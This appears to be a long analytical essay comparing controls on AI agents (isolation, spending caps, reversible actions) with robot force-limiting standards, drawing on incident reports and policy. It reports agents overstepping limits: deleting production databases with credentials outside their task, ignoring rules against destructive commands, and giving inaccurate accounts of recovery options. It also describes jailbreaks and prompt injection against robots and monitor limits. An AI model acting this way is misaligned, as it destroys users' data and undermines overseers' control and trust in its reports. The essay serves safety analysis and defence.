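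The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database. He tried it anyway and it worked. LatestLY reproduces his post about the recovery, dated 18 July, the same day as his post about the deletion. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data. After an accident, a person should test the recovery tools rather than ask the agent whether they work.

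Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The agent was doing development work but had access to the production database, which the finished application uses. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, a form of isolation that would have limited the same mistake to test data. It also improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

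### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes an accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the accident to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a mismatch in some login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

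To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used a single request to delete the volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same place.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

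Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was the disruption and the extra work.

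Railway already had a control that would have prevented nearly all of this, but it didn't cover the route the agent used. If a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the deletion took effect 48 hours later and the customer could cancel it before then, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to cancel the deletion. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

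Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he describes for scripts limit which projects or environments a program can change, not which operations it can carry out. A token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

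Cursor's agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The capped invoice agent could fail in the same way. If someone left the company's bank password in a folder the agent could read, the agent could log in to the bank directly and bypass the $500 limit.

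### Other deletions, and a disputed one

A cap on the number of deletions would have done little for PocketOS, which lost everything in one request. It could help more when an agent deletes items one after another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's work at that rate, about 466 files a second. If the operating system had required a person's approval after 100 deletions, the agent would have had to stop after about a fifth of a second, with 99.8% of the files intact.

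Backups don't always restore everything. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups saved only part of the data.

Reports of such accidents can also be wrong about the cause. In October 2026, news spread that an AI agent had erased a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). A working backup would have saved the season whoever deleted the footage. The show needs a complete re-edit and won't air until 2027.

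### The agent that gave away its tokens

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading agent belonging to OpenAI employee Nik Pash. According to ForkLog, Pash gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 in February 2026 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When somebody on X asked for 4 SOL (units of another cryptocurrency) to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent instead sent its entire holding of the new cryptocurrency, worth about $250,000.

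The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the mistake to a crash. The agent lost its record of what it owned and mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* reports that the recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens because there were too few buyers. The $441K in the first headline probably reflects a later price than the $250K in the second.

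Pash had put $50,000 at risk, but after the gifts the agent could lose several times as much. A starting balance is therefore a poor substitute for a cap, because it can grow. A $500 cap on each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have limited this loss to 0.2% of the tokens. The cap would have had to cover every currency in the wallet, not only SOL.

### Sixty-three runaway bills

A more mundane accident is an unexpectedly large bill for using AI models. Khan looked for such cases in the public bug reports of 21 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each starred by at least 1,000 users. Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", collected 167 candidates and kept 110, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. In most of the others, developers admitted that their software lacked a proper budget limit, or users asked for one.

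Khan sorted the 110 reports into eight types. The largest, with 27 reports, was agents that kept retrying something that had failed. In 22 reports, users couldn't properly see what their agents were costing. Another 13 involved agents that sent more and more text with each request, 12 involved software with no working overall budget, and 11 involved agents that handed work to other agents. The remaining 25 fell into the other three types. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately with the first.

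The individual losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Some developers had tried to control costs by limiting how many steps an agent could take, but one step can cost far more than another. In Khan's tests, some agents with step limits spent more than ten times the intended budget.

Khan warns that the catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because it contains only failures. The 63 cases could have come from a thousand runs or a billion. To reduce this problem, Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without searching for cost complaints, and found relevant reports in 12 of them. But that is the share of projects with at least one report, not the share of runs that go wrong. The same bias affects Khan's observation that nothing stopped the overrun in any of the cases before a user had paid, because people rarely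 report overruns that were stopped before they were charged.

### Money spent and money owed

A spending cap can stop a runaway bill but not a large debt, such as the three-year software contract that the invoice agent could sign. Options trading is a more extreme example. The seller of a put option receives a payment now and must buy shares at a fixed price later if the option's owner demands it. Traders often buy a second option to protect themselves if the price collapses.

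Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of an agent that sells a put on 100 shares at $100 a share and buys a protective put at $95. After paying for the second put, it keeps $100. If the shares become worthless, the agent must buy them for $10,000 but can sell them for $9,500. It loses $500 on the shares, or $400 after counting the $100 it kept.

Now suppose the protective option is missing and the agent still starts with $100. The table shows the result at different share prices when the options expire.

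| Share price | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | Gains $100 | Gains $100 |
| $95 | Loses $400 | Loses $400 |
| $50 | Loses $400 | Loses $4,900 |
| $0 | Loses $400 | Loses $9,900 |

A $500 spending cap would allow both trades, because each brings in money at the start. A cap on the worst possible loss would allow the first and reject the second, because the seller of a call option has to supply shares at a fixed price however expensive they become. An agent that sells an unprotected call on 100 shares with a fixed price of $100, for the same $1 a share, loses $19,900 if the shares reach $300, and there is no limit to how much it could lose.

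An attacker could cause this even with a truthful article. If an agent read that protective options usually expire without paying anything, it might stop buying them.

Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems, including eight interfaces that brokers provide for AI agents. Seventeen can trade without a mandatory human step on each order, 13 can reach an unlimited loss, and ten can do both. Of the 22 that can place orders, ten enforce some limit outside the model before the trade, but only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unlimited loss cap the size of an order.

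Human approval doesn't fully solve the problem either. Two brokers make the customer approve every order but still allow trades with unlimited losses, and a customer may approve one because it looks like a routine order that brings in money. A broker can prevent unlimited losses more reliably by refusing unprotected options, as Alpaca does. The two systems with the most safeguards had almost no public following.

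The survey measures what could happen, not how often it does. It relies on public documents, so it counts a safeguard as missing if a broker has it but never describes it. Wang and Saxena chose nine of the systems for variety, but the result doesn't depend on that choice, since eleven of the other 17 could also reach an unlimited loss. People have made the same mistake without AI. In 2018, a fund that sold unprotected natural gas options told about 290 clients that they had lost their money and might owe more.

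### A shop with $1,000

A small budget worked much better in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In this 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

The agent ran the shop poorly. It gave away goods, offered almost everyone a discount and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It lost the most money by buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

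The agent's instructions included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A firmer protection was that it couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person was involved in every purchase. Anthropic could afford to lose the whole $1,000. It lost about a fifth of that and learned a good deal about how the agent failed.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up with newer models and better tools, reports that loss-making weeks became rare. The agent still couldn't make payments, but it and a second agent acting as its manager were ready to commit the shop to a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions months in advance. Signing the contract would have cost nothing, but if the market price rose, the shop would have to pay the difference, which would be $540 at $2 a pound. The deal fell through when an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

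A version in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom did worse. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and could eventually place orders of up to $80 without approval. Journalists persuaded it to set every price to zero, and it gave away nearly all its stock. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* puts the loss at more than $1,000 within three weeks. This exceeded the starting balance, so that balance can't have been a hard limit. The $80 cap didn't limit the number of orders or the goods the agent could give away. A total budget would have limited spending on orders, and a rule against selling below cost would have prevented the giveaways.

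### Which controls would have helped?

The table's judgements are made in hindsight, which makes the missing control easy to name. Each "yes" holds only if the control was set up correctly and the agent had no way around it. The table also leaves out any accidents that a control prevented.

"Isolation" here means removing access that the agent didn't need for its job.

| Accident | Isolation | Scope cap | Spending cap | Reversibility |
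|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Yes | Probably | No | Yes; rollback worked |
| PocketOS database | Yes | Only if it counted the records inside the volume | No | Yes, with a delay on every route |
| 48,000 files | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes, with separate backups |
| Lobstar Wilde transfer | No | No | Yes, if it covered every currency | Yes, with a delay before transfers |
| Runaway model bills | No | No | Yes | No |
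| Newsroom shop | No | Partly, by limiting price changes | Partly | Partly, until customers took the goods |

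## How far does the robot precedent carry over to AI agents?

The robot precedent carries over fairly well to actions that software can count, such as payments, and badly to actions whose harm depends on what they mean, such as emails. Force limiting became workable because robots met six conditions:

- Harm had a unit, the newton.
- Researchers had measured how much force people could take.
- The harm stayed at the point of contact.
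- The machine had a physical limit on its speed and strength.
- Any installer could repeat the safety test.
- The robot didn't look for ways round its limits.

The invoice agent meets some of these conditions when it pays a bill and hardly any when it sends an email.

### Units and thresholds

A newton of force is the same from any robot, so one limit can cover thousands of different machines. A dollar limit can do the same for payments. But there is no comparable unit for a leaked supplier file or a false accusation of fraud, and the impact measures researchers have tested so far don't provide one.

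Companies can still rank actions without a unit. Dayos, a business software company among IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT support request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A ranking like this is enough to decide who approves what. But ranks can't be added, as a budget shared by many agents would require, so they can't show whether fifty moderate mistakes are worse than one severe one.

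US agencies haven't settled on a unit either. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the national standards institute and two security agencies, recommends that companies score the severity of incidents, but lists severity scores among the areas for future work. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 made federal agencies replace one term with the other.)

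The robot limits came largely from experiments that pressed on volunteers until they felt pain. No comparable experiment can set a spending cap for a company, so each company has to base its cap on what it can afford to lose. People's pain thresholds vary widely, but the losses companies can absorb vary far more. A $5,000 loss could close a corner shop but would barely affect a large manufacturer. ISO could publish one table of force limits for all adult workers, but a single set of spending caps would be too high for some companies and too low for others.

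### How far harm spreads, and how fast

A robot's blow injures the person it hits, and most of the damage is over once the arm has stopped and backed away, whereas an agent's mistake can cause further errors in later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. A cap on the agent's own action would apply only to the first step, entering a number in a field.

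Light robot arms also have a limit on their force that no program can raise. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) describes small arms whose design restricts the force they could apply to a person. An AI agent has no motor whose size could limit its actions. The same software can send one payment or a thousand, and only other software can stop it. The nearest equivalent is to limit what the agent has access to. An account that holds $5,000 and has no overdraft can't lose $50,000, provided that nobody tops it up and the agent can't borrow.

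In one respect, caps suit agents better than they suit robots. When Sanneman and colleagues interviewed European companies, a maker of consumer products complained that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics", although it also said that attitudes were changing. A speed limit slows every movement of a robot arm, including the harmless ones, whereas a $500 cap on an agent's payments delays only those above $500. If nine invoices in ten are smaller than that, the agent pays them at full speed.

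### Tests and workarounds

An installer can run a robot's arm into a force gauge and compare the reading with the limit. If the robot repeats the movement, the next reading should be about the same. A spending cap is just as simple to test, because ordinary code enforces it. IMDA recommends that staff attempt forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work.

Testing the agent's judgement is much harder. Suppose the company gives the agent 300 forged invoices and it pays none of them. An agent that pays 1% of forgeries would still pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. So the company can be fairly confident only that the agent pays less than 1% of forgeries like the ones it tried. If the developer updates the model, the company has to repeat the test.

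Security agencies worry most about the last condition. A robot arm doesn't search for the controller that limits its speed, but NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will often "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Their advice is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, so it may overstate the danger from an agent that reads invoices.

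Still, multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards, a common safety calculation, is unreliable when a machine searches for weaknesses. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, the calculation predicts that both will fail together once in a million. That is a reasonable estimate for a worn brake and a faulty sensor, but not for an agent that can keep trying until it gets past the first safeguard and then start on the second.

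### A new tool needs a new assessment

The principle from robotics that carries over best is that safety depends on the application, not the machine. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" for this reason. Adding a sharp gripper makes a safe arm dangerous, and adding a permission can do the same to an agent.

Suppose the company lets its capped invoice agent update suppliers' bank details. The $500 cap still limits the agent's own payments, but a hijacked agent can now replace a supplier's account number with an attacker's. If the clerk then pays that supplier $60,000 by hand, the money goes to the attacker. The cap doesn't cover the clerk's payments, so the company has to assess the agent again.

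One of IMDA's case studies shows a company doing this. Stability Solutions, a data company, has 26 internal agents with wide access to its information. It used a similar underlying system for an agent that talks to outsiders, but gave that agent a specially chosen set of data and has employees check outsiders' messages before the agent reads them.

Changes to agents are harder to track than changes to a robot's gripper, however. A factory knows when someone fits a new tool to an arm, but a developer can change an agent by updating its model, without anyone at the company using it doing anything. IMDA therefore advises companies to decide in advance which changes trigger a review. Some new tools also allow far more actions than a new gripper does. An agent that can operate a browser, for example, can do anything there that a person could, so approving that tool means approving all of those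 actions.

### Four modes of working with people

The four ways a robot can share a space with a person have rough counterparts among AI agents. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to a person who only reviews the records afterwards. IMDA doesn't compare these levels with robots, so the pairing in the table is an analogy. The last column shows how much of each agent design comes from IMDA.

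| Robot mode | Closest agent design | Does IMDA describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | The agent pauses while a clerk works on the same records | Partly; a person can pause the agent or take over |
| Hand guiding | A person approves every action | Yes |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The agent works alone but needs approval for critical steps | Yes |
| Power and force limiting | The agent acts without approval, within caps | Partly; nobody approves its actions, but the level doesn't depend on caps |

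In hand guiding, the robot stops when the operator lets go. An agent should likewise stop when nobody is available to approve its actions, and IMDA recommends refusing by default in that case. But a clerk can keep clicking "approve" without reading, which is like taping down the robot's safety switch. To detect this, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. If a clerk has approved 500 payments in a row at two seconds each, the company can't rely on those approvals.

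Separation monitoring is the weakest match. A scanner can measure how far a person is from a robot arm, but software has no similar way to measure how close an agent is to doing harm. An agent can go from reading a file to deleting a database in one request. The closest equivalent is a settlement delay, which puts time instead of distance between the agent's action and the harm.

### Robots driven by AI models

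Robots controlled by AI models combine the risks of a moving arm with those of an agent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes an early model of this kind, which interprets camera images and plain-language instructions and controls the robot directly. The model could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations, and further training could adapt it to a different robot body.

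This flexibility makes it hard to apply a standard that assesses applications, because an assessment requires knowing the task, the tool and the objects involved. A robot that takes spoken or written requests has no fixed task, and one that can pick things up can change its own tool, for example by using a padded gripper that the installer approved to hold a knife.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of such robots, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. A weak robot could do this slowly and gently, without touching the child. They argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm from an impact. This slightly understates the scope of the ISO standard, which also considers the tool and the objects the robot handles, but no force limit helps once the child is holding the knife.

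Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) makes the same point with hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. It also describes a case in which instructions framed as film dialogue led an AI system to have a robot deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards. Prompt injection also works on robots. Alt and colleagues report trials in which researchers used text on posters and bags to get past a robot's safety mechanisms, in varied lighting and from different distances and angles.

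Developers have therefore begun to check what an action means as well as how much force it uses. *Gemini Robotics* lists an understanding of "semantic safety" among the abilities that the robot models get from the general-purpose Gemini 2.0. That understanding is roughly the ability to tell from the situation whether an action is dangerous. The researchers at Penn Engineering and two other universities recommend giving the AI explicit written rules, checking safety at several stages of the system, and including information about safety in the training data.

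Written rules and training both rely on the model's judgement, which is the part most likely to fail. According to Alt and colleagues, models that recognise a danger in the abstract may still act unsafely in a specific situation. On one benchmark, making models reason about safety first made them safer but considerably less capable. A check on what an action means in context is also hard to certify, because nobody can list every situation that could arise in a kitchen with a child in it. Force limits are therefore still worth having, because a light, slow arm will do less damage if the model fails to notice the child and swings it.

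Alt and colleagues also worry that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove its limits, though they present this as hypothetical. Stopping many robots at once is a more immediate problem. A company can shut down software agents from one place, but it may have to send people to warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down robots. Keeping every robot connected to the network would avoid that, but it would also give attackers a way in.

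### Official guidance and the AI Kill Switch Act

Official guidance in Singapore and the United States recommends limits on agents but appears to let companies set the numbers. Singapore's IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect, preferably with fixed rules in software instead of written instructions. It mentions rate limits but doesn't specify a rate, and suggests human approval for payments above an amount the company chooses. Its advice on testing covers whether the agent completes its task, follows company procedures, uses the right tools and handles unexpected situations. Marketing-Interactive reported that IMDA was developing further guidelines for testing agents.

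The technical controls that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend are mostly forms of isolation. They include minimal access, a strict list of approved network addresses, restricted communication between agents and a way to shut agents down quickly. They don't include caps on the number or size of actions. The agencies do recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but they don't set a standard for passing.

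NIST's other work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is meant to produce voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on agent identity. Identity matters for caps because software can't keep a running total for an agent it can't identify. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but by 20 October 2026 it had posted only an outline for predictive AI.

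In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require AI developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" their systems down. A draft dated ten days before the bill's introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is weaker on throttling. It requires developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts, but the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring the ability to slow a model down.

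Throttling is the bill's closest equivalent to a robot's speed limit. It would give people more time to react to a long series of harmful actions, but not to a single one like the PocketOS deletion.

None of the numbers in the draft limits what an agent may do. The draft applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, so a company that merely uses an invoice agent would be exempt. The incidents it covers include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

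The draft also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 6 August 2026), Lieu cites AI models' hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill. The best-known of those hacks began in security tests, so the draft may not cover them.

A single legal limit on agents' actions would probably be premature, because nobody has a unit of harm or a measured threshold to base it on. A standard test for caps could come much sooner. A tester could request a payment over the limit, then two simultaneous payments that together exceed it, then restart the software and try again, checking each time which payments reached the bank. Companies could all use the same test, even if one caps payments at $500 and another at $50,000.

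## Which dangers call for isolation, and which for caps?

Caps suit dangers that build up from many small actions. Isolation suits dangers in which a single action can do more harm than anyone could accept. Four questions help a company decide which it is dealing with:

1. How bad is the worst single action?
2. Can somebody undo it?
3. How soon would somebody notice?
4. Can software count its size?

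The answers fit into a short calculation. Let M be the most that a company will accept losing between one check and the next, and let ℓ be the residual loss from the worst single action. The number of actions the company can allow between checks is

N = M / ℓ, rounded down

Suppose a shop's agent can refund up to $80 at a time, customers never return a mistaken refund, and the shop will accept losing $2,000 between checks. Then N, the number of refunds the agent can make between checks, is 25. The agent can make 25 refunds a day if somebody reviews them every evening, but only 25 a week if the review is weekly.

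Suppose the same agent could email the shop's customer list to a stranger, which would cost the shop $200,000 in claims and lost business. N is then 0.01, which rounds down to zero, so no rate limit is low enough. The shop has to block the agent's access to either the list or the email account.

The table applies the four questions to five dangers.

| Danger | Worst single action | Can somebody undo it? | When would somebody notice? | Can software count it? | Better control |
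|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $80 | Rarely | At the next review | Yes | Cap |
| Bad file edits | One file | Yes, from an earlier version | Within days | Yes | Cap |
| Deleted database | The whole business | Only with a delay or separate backups | Within minutes | Partly | Isolation, unless deletion is delayed |
| Leaked customer list | Every customer | No | Perhaps never | No | Isolation |
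| Dangerous design released | Many deaths | No | Perhaps only after its use | No | Isolation |

File edits suit caps even better than refunds do, because saved versions bring ℓ close to zero. As the database row shows, a designer can sometimes change whether a danger calls for isolation or a cap. A delay on every deletion would have changed this at PocketOS.

### Why a cap can't contain a dangerous design

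AI models are becoming useful for biological research that could help or harm people. Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Models of this class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

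A design like that might fit in one message, so limiting a user to one answer a day wouldn't help. Nobody could take the design back, and the developer might not hear of it until somebody had used it. Cutting the model off from the internet wouldn't help either if the user is the danger, because the answer reaches the user as ordinary output. The developer has to keep the ability from that user by blocking the topic or withholding the model.

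Osogami proposes a similar division for agents in general. Designers would exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from what the agent can do, and would cap how long it can run unsupervised with the remaining actions. This works when the dangerous action has its own tool. But Osogami lists generating a document as an acceptable action, and a document could contain a dangerous design.

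### What each approach costs

The main drawback of isolation is that it makes an agent less useful. The isolated invoice agent, for example, can't email a supplier about a missing order number. Human approval takes up the user's attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts, and that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. As a rough estimate, if an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, the user spends about 33 minutes a day reading requests and refuses about seven. With 84% fewer prompts, the user reads 16, which takes about five minutes.

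Removing prompts clearly saves time. Whether it improves safety depends on which prompts disappear and how carefully users read the rest, and a count of prompts doesn't measure either.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. That may be a better use of attention, but it requires the user to notice when the agent is going wrong, which is harder when commands are more complicated or several agents are running at once.

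A firm boundary can therefore give an agent more freedom. If the agent can't reach anything outside a folder, and the company has a copy of the folder, the agent can rewrite or delete anything inside without asking. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. A fence gives a robot the same kind of freedom. So does a cap on spending. If a company can afford to lose $500 and sets the cap there, a clerk doesn't need to approve a $60 payment.

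However, this freedom is only as safe as the boundary. If a company stops checking individual actions and an approved address turns out to accept file uploads, the company has lost both the isolation and the checks.

### The cost of not deploying

Companies also lose money by keeping a useful agent isolated. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. It argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown. It also argues that companies now lose so much more by not deploying agents that the balance favours adoption, provided developers can make the products safe.

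The argument is reasonable if we consider only averages. Suppose an agent saves a company $2,000 each working day, but has a one in 1,000 chance each day of a failure that costs $200,000. The average loss is $200 a day, which leaves a net gain of $1,800. With wider access, the agent would save $4,000 a day, but a failure would cost $2 million. With the same chance of failure, the average loss would be $2,000 a day, which leaves a net gain of $2,000, so wider access looks slightly better.

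But over 250 working days, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. A company that could survive losing $200,000 but not $2 million would be accepting a more than one-in-five chance of ruin for an extra $200 a day. The average doesn't show this risk, so a company should first ask how bad the worst action is. Anthropic concludes that engineers should limit the possible damage, though it also sells agents and so benefits when customers give them more to do.

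Competition adds to the pressure to loosen safety guardrails. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that executives fear they will fall behind if they show restraint, and that when one company refuses work on safety grounds, another is likely to accept it.

### Withholding a whole model

A developer that refuses to release a model isolates the whole system from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. The main concern was hacking. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the model could find very large numbers of software flaws and write code to exploit them.

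Anthropic still let some organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

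Wider access depended on better safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, it switched from isolating the whole model to isolating its most dangerous abilities. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Approved security organisations could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

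This boundary is less firm than a missing network connection, because a classifier can make mistakes. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before they are widely used.

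The safeguards also block harmless work. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about biology. Because the weaker model answered most biology questions, a biologist might have encountered it in nearly every session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Better classifiers would justify that, but complaints alone aren't evidence about the risk of relaxing the safeguards.

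### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

Developers also use some models that they don't sell. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for programming, agents' work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, so it wasn't simply held back for safety.

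The argument became more urgent in November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

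Anthropic is right about this. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers and strangers, but not against misbehaviour by the model itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI. A developer's computers are also a particularly bad place for an untrustworthy agent, since they hold the code, training data and security controls for the next model.

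OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a company shouldn't use a model to help build its successor if the model is too dangerous to release, because monitors that can't catch it helping a customer make a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the next model's training. Patel would let a model work on its successor only after 90 days of public use, with safeguards against misuse. Brinton likewise argues in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that developers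 should use only released models for their own research.

The argument is strong if the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, and weaker if the worry is that people will misuse it. A public filter on biology questions has to withstand huge numbers of strangers, some of whom will keep trying to get past it. A company's own researchers are fewer, and the company knows who they are. Public release is also hard to undo, because a developer can withdraw a model but can't take back the answers it has already given.

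Patel's rule adds public release to a waiting period proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

A waiting period is a rate limit. If each model helps build the next and every other step takes no time, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 14-day wait allows 26. The wait gives people time to find problems, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last. If a single new model is too dangerous, the developer has to isolate it or not build it.

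### Three positions on containment

Yampolskiy argues that containment can't make the most capable systems safe. He focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself because it is the hardest kind to control. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. But he thinks partial safety isn't good enough when the possible harm is human extinction, and he points out that nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable.

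Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that the lack of a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Still, the point about partial safety is a good reason not to rely on caps for the worst dangers. If M is zero, N is zero too. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills reach a similar practical conclusion and would stop training stronger models. Neither argument is much reason for a company to stop an invoice agent from making $60 payments.

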